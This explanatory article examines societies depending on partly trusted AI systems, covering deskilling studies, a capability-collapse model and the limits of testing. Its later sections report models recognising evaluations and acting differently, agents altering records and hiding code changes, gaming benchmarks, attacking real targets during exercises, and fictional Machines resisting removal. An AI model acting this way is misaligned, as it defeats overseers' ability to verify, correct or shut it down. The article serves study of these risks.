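# Depending for survival on an AI system that is only partly trusted

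## What does it mean to need a system that is only partly trusted?

People depend on a partly trusted AI system when they need it for something vital, such as food, power, medicine or defence, but cannot establish that it will always behave as they require. Switching it off would harm them, though leaving it on might harm them more. As of December 2026, nobody has documented a society that depends on a single AI system for its survival, so knowledge of the problem comes from partial cases, formal models and older human arrangements, such as a state's reliance on an army strong enough to overthrow it.

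Suppose that a country of forty million people gives an AI system the job of balancing its power grid, which means matching generation to demand from second to second. If the two drift apart, protective equipment starts disconnecting power stations, and then cities. At first the system only advises human dispatchers. It saves fuel and handles rooftop panels, home batteries and car chargers far better than the dispatchers do, so the country installs millions more of these devices. Fifteen years later, no human team could balance the grid, most of the dispatchers have retired, and the old control software no longer fits the equipment. Then an auditor notices that during three heatwaves the system routed power around one province in a way that no engineer can explain. The power stayed on throughout, and the routing may have been good engineering.

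That country is in a state of *dependence*, meaning that losing the system would cause serious harm before a replacement could be working. The *cost of stopping*, or D, is the harm a shutdown would do given the alternatives that exist at that moment. It depends as much on the country's preparations as on the system's importance. A *fallback* is another way of providing the service, by people or simpler machines, that works without the system. If dispatchers could keep hospitals and water pumps running on a reduced grid, for example, the country would have a fallback and D would be smaller. A second copy of the same AI would not count as a fallback, since it would probably have the same faults. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, recommends preserving a human fallback wherever an AI system can take high-risk or irreversible actions.

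The *operator* is the company or state body that runs the system and can change or withdraw it. After the audit, the operator would want *verification*, which means obtaining evidence through testing, inspection or proof that the system will behave as required. Among other things, it would want to verify the system's *alignment*, the degree to which the system pursues what the people it serves want it to pursue. Poor alignment could lead to *defection*, in which the system acts against the people who rely on it, openly or by withholding its help. In the meantime, the country has *partial trust*, enough confidence to use the system for some purposes but not enough to rule out that it would cause grave harm.

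### Relying without trusting

Needing something is different from trusting it, though everyday speech blurs the two. The philosopher Annette Baier illustrated the difference in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) with the example of a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. The customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, so they still rely on the shop, though they no longer trust the people around them. They may count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners, or on the shopkeeper's concern for profit, and neither requires anyone to wish them well. Baier took trust to be reliance on another's good will, and as a first approximation she defined it as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

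Whether a machine can have good will is disputed. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025), a dialogue between social scientists and roboticists, argues that people rely on a robot as they rely on a tool, though it can disappoint them by malfunctioning or because they overrated it. On that view, the country never trusted its grid system. This use of the word is defensible, but the problem is just as serious, because a capable system pursuing the wrong aims could do most of the harm to its users that ill will could. AI researchers often use a less demanding definition of trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability and reliance as acting on the advice.

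A harder objection is that trust may not come in parts. The robotics dialogue quotes the philosopher Lars Hertzberg, who held that if I distrust someone in certain respects, I have kept the final judgement for myself and so have not really placed my trust in that person. Partial trust would then be a contradiction. Baier's account leaves room for it, because she treats trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. Parents can trust a babysitter with their child but not with the decorating, and in her example a babysitter who paints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant it kindly. The grid authority could likewise trust its system with routine balancing but not with deciding which province loses power. It would presumably also log every command. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*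 raises the question of whether someone who monitors another past some threshold of vigilance still trusts at all. Perhaps the authority would not, but it is responsible for forty million people and can accept monitoring the system without trusting it.

Baier also pointed out that people cannot look after everything they value by themselves, so they must let others into positions where they can help but can also do harm. For example, a system that can keep a hospital supplied in a storm can also cut off its supplies.

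Many people already use AI tools that they only partly trust. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 US adults, reported in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 51% used AI tools for research, while 21% trusted AI-generated information most of the time or almost always. In YouGov figures from October 2026, cited in Search Engine Journal's *Your Audience Uses AI But Doesn’t Trust It*, 55% of Americans with at least one concern about AI used it weekly, compared with 61% of those with none. Neither poll measured dependence, since few people would come to serious harm if they lost access to a chatbot for a week. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a small interview study, comes closer to explaining why people depend on a system they don't fully trust. Students complained that AI was terrible at maths but used it anyway because they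 had nobody else to ask at two in the morning.

### What the doubt is about

A country that only partly trusts its grid system may doubt the system's competence, its aims, or its operator. The system could get the forecast for a cold evening badly wrong even if its aims are what everyone wants. It could also balance the grid superbly while pursuing something its users never asked for, and the odd routing in the heatwaves might be a sign of that. Even if the system itself is fine, the operator could double the fee every winter, cut off a province in a political quarrel, or go bankrupt.

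Evidence about one of these doubts is of little use in settling the others. Fifteen years of steady supply is good evidence of competence. It is weaker evidence about aims, because a system with quite different aims might also maintain the supply for as long as good service kept it in place. It is almost no evidence about an operator whose owners can change overnight. The doubts also need different remedies, which can conflict. Making the system more competent removes the doubt about competence but makes the doubt about its aims more serious, since a more capable system could do more damage if those aims were wrong.

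Some writers think that trusting an AI system is almost entirely a matter of trusting its operator. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) argues that trust in AI is trust in the relationships users have, through the machine, with the developers, deployers and lawmakers behind it, and that talk of trustworthy artefacts hides those people's responsibility. Much of the public seems to have similar concerns. In the YouGov figures, 48% of US adults lacked trust in AI companies, about as many as worried about accuracy (46%), and only 5% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought that organisations representing their interests were driving AI development. But this account is incomplete, because an honest operator may be just as unable as its customers to verify what the system will do, and its honesty then offers no assurance about the system's aims.

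### Two ways of being wrong

After the auditor's finding, the country must decide whether to keep the system running. It could shut down a safe system, causing needless deaths in the blackout, or keep running a dangerous one.

Dependence makes a needless shutdown more harmful. If the country had switched the system off needlessly in its first year, the dispatchers would have taken over and the fuel bill would have gone up. By year fifteen, with the dispatchers retired, the same mistake could black out cities for weeks. But if the chance that the system had harmful aims was one in fifty in the first year, the dispatchers' retirement did not change it, because what a system will do depends on how its developers trained it and on who controls it. A minister would therefore be wrong to reason that the grid system must be safe because the country could not survive without it.

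Fifteen years of service do provide evidence about the system, and a utility with so much at stake may pay for better inspection. Both could reduce the doubt. But the reduction would come from observing and inspecting the system, which the country could have done while keeping its dispatchers.

There is also reason to think that dependence makes the second mistake more likely, because people hesitate. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method of accident analysis to AI, describes human controllers who recognise that they should take a system offline but are unwilling to. Revenue, essential services or powerful people's investments may depend on the system, and sometimes the decision-makers have staked their own reputations on it and resist admitting the problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026)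 adds that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access it needs to intervene, yet find intervening increasingly difficult because it lacks a workable alternative. Both analyses are conceptual, and neither measures how often such hesitation happens. The chance of disaster that would justify the near-certain losses of a shutdown can partly be calculated, and D is one of the terms in that calculation.

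### Where the idea comes from

Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909) is an early portrayal of this kind of dependence. People live underground in single cells, where the Machine supplies their air, light, food and conversation. The outer air would kill them, so those who visit the surface wear respirators. The respirators are later abolished, and hardly anyone objects, because by then going outside seems pointless and a little vulgar. Each worker also understands his own duties better and his neighbour's less, until nobody alive understands the whole Machine. When gasping sounds interrupt the music and beds fail to appear, people complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which eventually confesses that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. After the final breakdown, crowds in the tunnels scream for respirators. The catastrophe comes from decay rather than any plot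 by the Machine. The story shows how the harm from stopping grows while everything still works, as people give up their fallbacks and come to depend on the Machine for its own repair.

Four decades later, Asimov imagined machines that had aims. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (1950), a Machine directs the economy of each of the world's four regions. Small errors appear, such as a surplus of steel and a canal two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, wants someone to check the Machines. The director of research replies that no human could, because the Machines were produced over ten rounds in which each artificial brain helped design a more complicated one. When Byerley's staff ask a Machine about the discrepancy, it answers that the matter admits of no explanation.

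The robot psychologist Susan Calvin then guesses that the Machines are protecting themselves by quietly easing their opponents out of positions of influence. She reasons that they must not let humanity come to harm, and that their own destruction would harm it by wrecking the economy. This idea was Asimov's addition, and it is uncomfortable because the Machines mean well. Their reason to resist removal grows stronger as people come to need them more. Byerley asks how anyone can take a chance on Calvin being right, and she tells him that he must. The story also shows how uneven dependence can be. An official in the Tropics calls the Machine a labour-saving convenience that his region could manage without, while in the East it plans the yeast cultures that feed 1.7 billion people.

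The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) made the case without fiction in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*. He was answering people who scoffed at the idea, raised by the novelist Samuel Butler in the previous century, that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener pointed to draughts-playing programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. People might understand such a machine in principle, but too late, because it works faster than they can follow. He compared their position to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand because the muscles send back no information about where the limbs are. Similarly, an off switch does not help if its owner lacks the information to use it in time. Wiener therefore advised that where people cannot interfere efficiently with a running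 machine, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire. He doubted that control would come easily, because owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient and cannot have both completely.

One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory set to maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by producing unsaleable stock. The owner would have been better off stopping it six months earlier, and the whole difficulty is finding that out in time. Wiener did not consider an owner who knows the factory should stop but depends on it too much to stop it.

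*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in *Wired*, quotes a passage about how people could come to depend on machines for survival. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned only on turning the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski supposed that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions that kept society running were too complex for human beings to make. At that stage, he wrote, turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". He did not suppose that machines would seize power or that people would choose to hand it over. Joy called the bombings murderous and criminally insane, but admitted with some difficulty that he saw merit in the reasoning of this passage.

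Kaczynski added the idea of drift, in which a series of sensible steps leads to a position nobody chose, and the extreme value of D, at which stopping destroys the people who stop. His argument is a conjecture, not supported by any actual case, and the word "suicide" assumes that no fallback has survived. Sienicki and Sienicki do not think the outcome inevitable. Independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for changing over can all reduce the harm from an interruption. They propose testing whether people could reverse the delegation in practice, regardless of their formal rights.

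## How does a society come to need an AI system?

Four kinds of change could bring a society to the point Kaczynski described, where it can no longer safely turn the machines off. People stop practising a skill once a machine does the work. Employers stop keeping the old equipment and the staff who understood it. Competitors who delegate more outperform those who delegate less. Attackers with their own AI may move too fast for human defenders. Each change raises D, the harm that stopping would cause. Only the loss of skill has much experimental evidence behind it.

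### Skills that people stop practising

The classic account is "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and flight decks. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who must watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching because nobody can pay attention for long to a display where almost nothing happens. When operators do have to take over, the plant is already behaving abnormally, so they need more skill than before, yet they have had less practice.

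Bainbridge also noticed that an automated plant can keep its human backup for one generation of staff and lose it in the next, without any change to the machinery. The first operators learned their trade by running the plant by hand, but their successors never acquire that skill. She concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the most spending on training.

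The nearest thing to a direct test in medicine comes from four Polish endoscopy centres. In late 2021 they introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and they switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

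Detection fell, but a before-and-after comparison cannot establish why. The mix of patients may have changed, because Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the drop. But with the AI switched on, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than their doctors had managed without it a few months earlier. Lost skill could explain that only if it cancelled out all the AI's benefit, whereas a change in the mix of patients would have lowered detection both with and without the AI.

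A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after it, a difference well within chance. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3% without it, but their first and last phases were about equal once the analysis adjusted for differences between individual doctors. This design does not isolate cause either, since every doctor went through the phases in the same order and could have improved with time. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. If they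 are right, a hospital that lost its AI would find fewer polyps for a while and then recover. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

Randomised experiments can show cause, and the best known took place in a Turkish high school. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) assigned about fifty classes, with nearly a thousand students, to practise mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chat window, a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints but withheld answers, or their books alone. The plain version raised practice marks by 48%, but its users scored 17% lower than the books-only group on a later exam taken without help. The tutor raised practice marks by 127%, and its users scored about the same as the books-only group on the exam.

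The experiment assigned tools to classes at random, so the AI did cause the lower marks. But the exam covered topics the students were still learning, so they had failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one they had already mastered. This difference matters less over a generation, since a society that stops producing new dispatchers eventually has none. Bastani and colleagues also report that the students with the plain chat window did not think they had learned less, so a country might get little warning from the people whose skills were failing to develop.

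Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested adults on fractions, which most of them had learned long ago. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, 585 people worked through eleven problems, and some of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar until the last three. This group solved 71% of the final problems, against 77% for the control group. Assignment was random here too, so the effect is causal, but it is small and appeared within a session of about 15 minutes. That is too short a time to forget fractions, so reduced effort is a likelier explanation, and how long it lasts is unknown. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which surveys these and similar experiments, says that they do not by themselves establish durable loss of skill.

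Aviation has a much longer history of automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots on routine and non-routine flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much of the automation was in use. The pilots, including those who said they rarely practised, could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. The experiment could measure how automation affects a particular flight, but not what years of it had done to these pilots, because no comparable group had flown without it. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach and concluded that automation does erode fine-motor flying skills.

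If the 747 result holds elsewhere, a fallback could be less reliable than it looks. A retired dispatcher called back to run the grid might remember how to open a breaker but be slow to work out which one to open.

### Equipment and staff that nobody replaces

People lose skills gradually and can regain some of them, but a utility cannot go back to a control room it has sold. Suppose the grid authority keeps 200 dispatchers on standby at €80,000 each, or €16 million a year. After fifteen years without a failure, it has spent €240 million on people who have never had to act, and reviewers will ask why at every budget review. The better the AI system performs, the weaker the case for the standby team appears, even though the team is only valuable in a failure that has not yet happened.

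Meanwhile, the job itself changes. The grid country's original dispatchers balanced a few hundred power stations. If they came back, they would face millions of batteries and car chargers on a grid designed around an AI system. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) forecast a similar long-run change in hospitals, with departments reorganising their work around AI and reducing human oversight. They do not measure how far this has gone.

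Staff also know things that no manual contains. When the last person who has restarted the grid from a complete blackout retires, the authority has no one left who can do the job, or teach it, from experience. It can train replacements, but they will have to learn from documents and simulators, and the time they take counts towards D.

### Competition between those who delegate

An organisation that foresees its dependence on an AI system may still be unable to avoid it. Imagine two supermarket chains. One lets an AI system do all its ordering, dismisses its buyers and cuts its prices by 3%. The other would like to keep its buyers in case the system fails, but its customers compare prices every week and never see the buyers, so it must do the same or lose business. If it does, the region has no one left who knows how to order its food, even though neither chain made a foolish decision.

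*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that such races amplify other risks by pushing organisations to deploy systems before testing them adequately. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) goes further, arguing that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people. Firms needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, so people could make demands of both. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to meet their demands, even if every AI system works as designed and none seeks power. The effects also spread from one institution to another. For example, a government that wanted to slow the process would depend for revenue on an economy that AI increasingly ran.

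As D rises, the people who would bear the harm also have less say over whether to stop, which the explanation based on loss of skill leaves out. The argument is theoretical, and its weakest point is probably the assumption that competition always rewards more delegation. Some customers pay for resilience, and a regulator can require every supermarket chain to keep employing buyers, so that none undercuts the others by dismissing them. There is no such regulator between countries, and a state that fears falling behind a rival militarily has a stronger motive to delegate than a shop does.

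### Threats that people are too slow to meet

In the cases so far, people once did the work themselves, but a society might also come to need AI for a task that no human has ever been able to do. Grey and Segerie describe how AI could let a single motivated attacker do what used to take a team, and how AI-written malware could cripple a country's financial system or infrastructure. Suppose an attacker's system can find and exploit a flaw in a hospital network within ten minutes, while the hospital's security staff need two hours to understand what is happening. A defensive AI that closes the flaw in three minutes is then the only defence fast enough. The hospital is exposed whenever that AI is switched off, and an attacker who learns of a planned shutdown can wait for it.

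Practice is little help here, because the staff were never fast enough. The hospital also cannot avoid the need by declining to adopt AI, because the need comes from the attackers' use of it. That need could arise in months, whereas a profession takes decades to fade. A fallback would have to make speed matter less, for instance by keeping paper records or by letting the hospital disconnect its wards from the network and keep treating patients.

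The claim that only AI can meet a threat also deserves some suspicion, because whoever sells the defensive system profits when people believe it. But outsiders can check the claim by timing the attacks and the human response, and by seeing whether a slower but sturdier arrangement would have limited the damage.

### Could human capability collapse suddenly?

Everything above could happen slowly enough for people to notice and respond. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that it might not. They built a mathematical model in which capability and delegation feed on each other. Human capability, H, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is full competence. The share of tasks that people delegate to AI also runs from 0 to 1, and is written q here because D already stands for the cost of stopping. Capability changes over time according to

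$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-q) - \beta H q$$

The first term on the right is learning, at a rate α. Learning requires practice, so the term shrinks as people delegate more, and it builds on existing skill, so it is slow when H is near zero. The small number ε, set at 0.01, allows people to relearn even from nothing. The second term is forgetting, at a rate β, which grows with the share of work delegated and with the amount of skill there is to lose. The second equation describes delegation:

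$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \gamma (K-H)\,q(1-q) + \delta\, q(1-q)\,\bar{q}$$

K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when K exceeds H, and γ measures how sensitive they are to that difference. They also copy one another. δ measures this social pressure, and q̄ is the average delegation in the population. The factor q(1−q) keeps delegation between 0 and 1 and makes it change slowly near either end.

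While K is below 1, the equations have two stable states, to which the population returns after a small disturbance. In one, people are fully capable and delegate nothing, and in the other they have no capability and delegate everything. A population between the two drifts towards one or the other depending on where it starts, because delegation lowers H, which widens the gap between K and H and so encourages more delegation.

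Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people, with some random variation, for 200 time steps, and found that a modest improvement in the AI removed most of the people's capability. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but it ended at 0.594 when K was 0.85, 0.162 when K was 0.90 and 0.045 when K was 0.95.

The sudden drop depends on how the simulation is set up. In the equations alone, the self-reliant state remains stable until K reaches 1, but random variation pushes the simulated people out of it earlier. They also start with a capability of about 0.8, so the collapse begins soon after the AI overtakes them. A different starting level would probably move the threshold.

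The data don't show whether the threshold exists. Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate separately to education, endoscopy, navigation and aviation, using a single measured decline for each, and almost any falling curve can pass through one point. Two of the four are doubtful as measurements of forgetting. The education figure is the 17% from the Turkish school, where students had failed to learn rather than forgotten. For aviation, they treated a 38% failure rate from Casner and Schooler (2014), *Thoughts in Flight*, as a 38% loss of capability. That study examined what pilots were thinking about while they used automation. It had 18 pilots, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, so each one accounts for more than five percentage points. The model also tracks school mathematics scores in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, but there it is driven by the spread of the internet.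 Park and colleagues themselves write that the evidence supports their decay rates, while the threshold is a hypothesis derived from the model.

Their table also makes the threshold hard to take literally. They estimated K by dividing AI scores by expert human scores on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law. K was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023, already at the threshold, and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. By that measure, the professions have had AI at or above the threshold for more than three years, yet the Norwegian doctors lost nothing measurable. The model could still be right, because its time steps correspond to no fixed number of months and a slow collapse could be under way. But the result suggests that exam scores are a poor guide to how much work people hand over to AI.

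The claim that the collapse would be irreversible is weaker still. Park and colleagues state that people who had lost all capability would need about 2,000 time units to regain half of full capability, even with the AI gone. Their first equation, with their own values of α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01 and no delegation, gives about 92. The figure of 2,000 matches 1/(αε), a rough timescale that ignores how learning speeds up as skill returns. In this model, continued delegation traps people because nobody relearns a job that the machine is still doing. That may be enough to trap a society that needs the job done every day.

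The model's best-known policy result is that compulsory practice preserves capability. With K at 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but the result is still well below 0.5, the level they treat as resilient, and reaching that level took 40% practice. Occasional breakdowns had a similar effect. Capability ended at 0.127 with a perfectly reliable AI and at 0.346 with one that was unavailable a quarter of the time, which illustrates Bainbridge's point about reliable systems. The direction of these results is believable, but their size depends on a threshold that nobody has observed.

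Park and colleagues gave their simulated people two skills to test whether people who delegate one task can use the freed time to get better at another. Moving the freed time to the second skill raised total capability slightly, but only while the AI was good at the first skill and poor at the second. Once the AI was good at both, people's abilities in both collapsed.

### How far has dependence gone?

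Colonoscopy is an unusually clear case because hospitals have switched the AI off. The Polish centres did this on set dates, and their doctors carried on without it. The Norwegian doctors stopped using it altogether. On the most pessimistic reading of the Polish figures, doctors working unaided missed adenomas in about six more patients in every hundred than they would have before AI arrived. Some of those growths will become cancers, so the harm is real, but the service continues and D is small. Airline crews can also still fly by hand, though the simulator studies raise some doubts about this.

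In both cases the machine assists a person who is present throughout and still does much of the job. Dependence could be much deeper where an AI system acts by itself, as in the imaginary grid. It is uncertain how far real power grids, water supplies and emergency services depend on AI in December 2026, and there is far less public evidence on whether their staff could still manage without it than there is for colonoscopy. A planned shutdown, with people standing by and someone recording what fails and for how long, would reveal much more than a count of installed AI products, since a hospital may need none of its twenty products and a grid may be unable to run without its only one.

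Ibrahim and colleagues sorted 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, and found that people relying on AI without adequate checks accounted for a sustained share of them between 2015 and 2025. Such reports are not a substitute for evidence of dependence, because someone who accepts a wrong answer from a machine may be perfectly able to work without it. More relevant to dependence is their warning that several organisations in infrastructure, health care or public safety may buy the same AI system, so that a flaw in it affects all of them together. A hospital that planned to send its patients to a neighbour during an outage would then find that the neighbour's system was down too.

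## Why can testing not settle whether the system is safe?

A country that doubts an AI system it depends on can try to resolve the doubt by testing. This works fairly well for frequent failures. But showing that a disaster is rare enough takes more trials than anyone can run, and if the country doubts the system's aims, it may learn almost nothing from extra trials.

### How many clean trials are enough?

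Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is then (1−p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set that chance at 5% and solve for p:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

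After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Three hundred such trials support a claim that the system fails less than 1% of the time, and supporting a claim that it fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. If engineers then repair the fault, they have changed the system, and strictly speaking they must start the count again.

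For the imaginary grid, fifteen years without a national blackout give an upper bound of 3/15 a year, or one blackout every five years. Counting seconds instead of years gives nearly half a billion trials but the same yearly bound, because the smaller rate per second applies to many more seconds. To show that such blackouts happen less than once a century, the authority would need 300 years without one.

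Engineers met this problem long before modern AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines the standard for flight-critical systems, which is roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this standard takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand computers running side by side would still need 34 years. The paper also considers a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a thousand hours, and their failures are independent, all three should fail together only once in a billion hours. But at these rates, showing that the failures are independent takes as much testing as before.

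Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked at what a clean record should do to the beliefs of someone who started with no strong opinion. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that it survives a further time t is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

By this calculation, after fifteen years without a failure, the grid has only an even chance of getting through the next fifteen, and 99% confidence that it will would take a record of 1,485 years. People with good prior reasons for confidence, such as a mathematical proof that a short program is correct, can be much more confident than this, but most of their confidence then comes from the proof. They have weaker prior reasons for confidence in a large neural network, because its developers trained its behaviour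 instead of writing it.

### Tests that leave out the situation that matters

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. Suppose that one in every hundred situations the grid system will face is unlike anything in its tests. Even after three million clean trials, the system could still fail in every one of those situations, giving an overall failure rate of about 1%. The problem is similar but milder for rare conditions that the record does include. If the system has handled ten severe heatwaves without failing, the relevant n is ten, and its chance of failing in the next one could be as high as 26%.

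With language models, small differences between a test and real use can change the result. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published advice on test design in November 2026. As Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company warned that scores can shift with the order of the answer options, and that a model that handles the first message of a conversation well may go wrong by the fifth. A test can also reward the wrong behaviour. A model that refuses every question about suicide does well on a test that counts refusals, even though it fails people who need help.

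The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. One reason is that developers improve their models on the tests they know about. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog notes substantial progress on scenarios in which earlier models had resorted to blackmail, but it also describes new scenarios in which agents altered records, hid a code change or coached a human to act for them.

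A model could do better on the old scenarios because its aims have improved or because it has become familiar with that kind of scenario. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, thinks outsiders can seldom tell which. She writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to game the benchmarks that companies report. Christiano and Wiblin similarly report in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

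### Systems that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a test than in real use, whereas flight software runs the same way in a laboratory as in the air. The model responds to whatever is in front of it, and that often includes clues that the situation is staged, such as a made-up company that serves only to present a moral dilemma. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

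At least some models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also reasoned more often that it was in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if it treated the situation as a test and more if it treated it as real. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, though the experiment does not establish how much.

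According to the International AI Safety Report, models have distinguished tests from real use more often since its previous edition, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Suppose again that the chance of the grid system having harmful aims is one in fifty, and that a system with such aims would reveal them in one trial in a hundred. A thousand clean trials would then lower the chance of harmful aims to below one in a million. Now suppose there is an even chance that a harmful system would recognise every test and behave perfectly. The same thousand trials would lower the chance of harmful aims only to about one in a hundred, and a million more would leave it there. The remaining risk depends on how well the system can recognise tests,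 and more tests of the same kind provide no information about that.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents during hacking exercises built by one outside partner. The partner told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. The models lacked the monitoring and filters that Anthropic adds to its products, though Anthropic says they had their normal safety training.

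These incidents are weak evidence about what the models would do to targets they knew were real, but better evidence that a model can do real damage because it is wrong about where it is. Anthropic's early analysis, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, attributed the incidents to the test set-up but also found recklessness and "motivated reasoning", in which a model explains away evidence that conflicts with its assumptions.

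### Good behaviour when little is at stake

A treasurer who would steal a million from an unwatched account may handle petty cash honestly for decades, because taking ten euros is not worth losing the job. Those decades are little evidence of what the treasurer would do with the million. For the same reason, the grid system's fifteen good years are weak evidence about its aims if people would have noticed and corrected any misbehaviour. No test can settle the matter, because the system would need a real chance to defect successfully, and giving it that chance would expose people to the danger the test is meant to rule out.

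A large sample can hide this gap. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four. It then searched roughly 481 million, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else of similar severity. Four in 481 million is a tiny proportion, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of a route to the internet. It would be more informative to know how often models that had a route and a reason to use it refrained from using it.

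The best-documented judgement that current models are safe also depends largely on what they cannot do. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, as of July 2026, as low. It argued that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model, given its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, and its alignment tests. If it had missed such misalignment, it thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The low rating therefore depends mostly on the claim that Anthropic would have noticed the misalignment.

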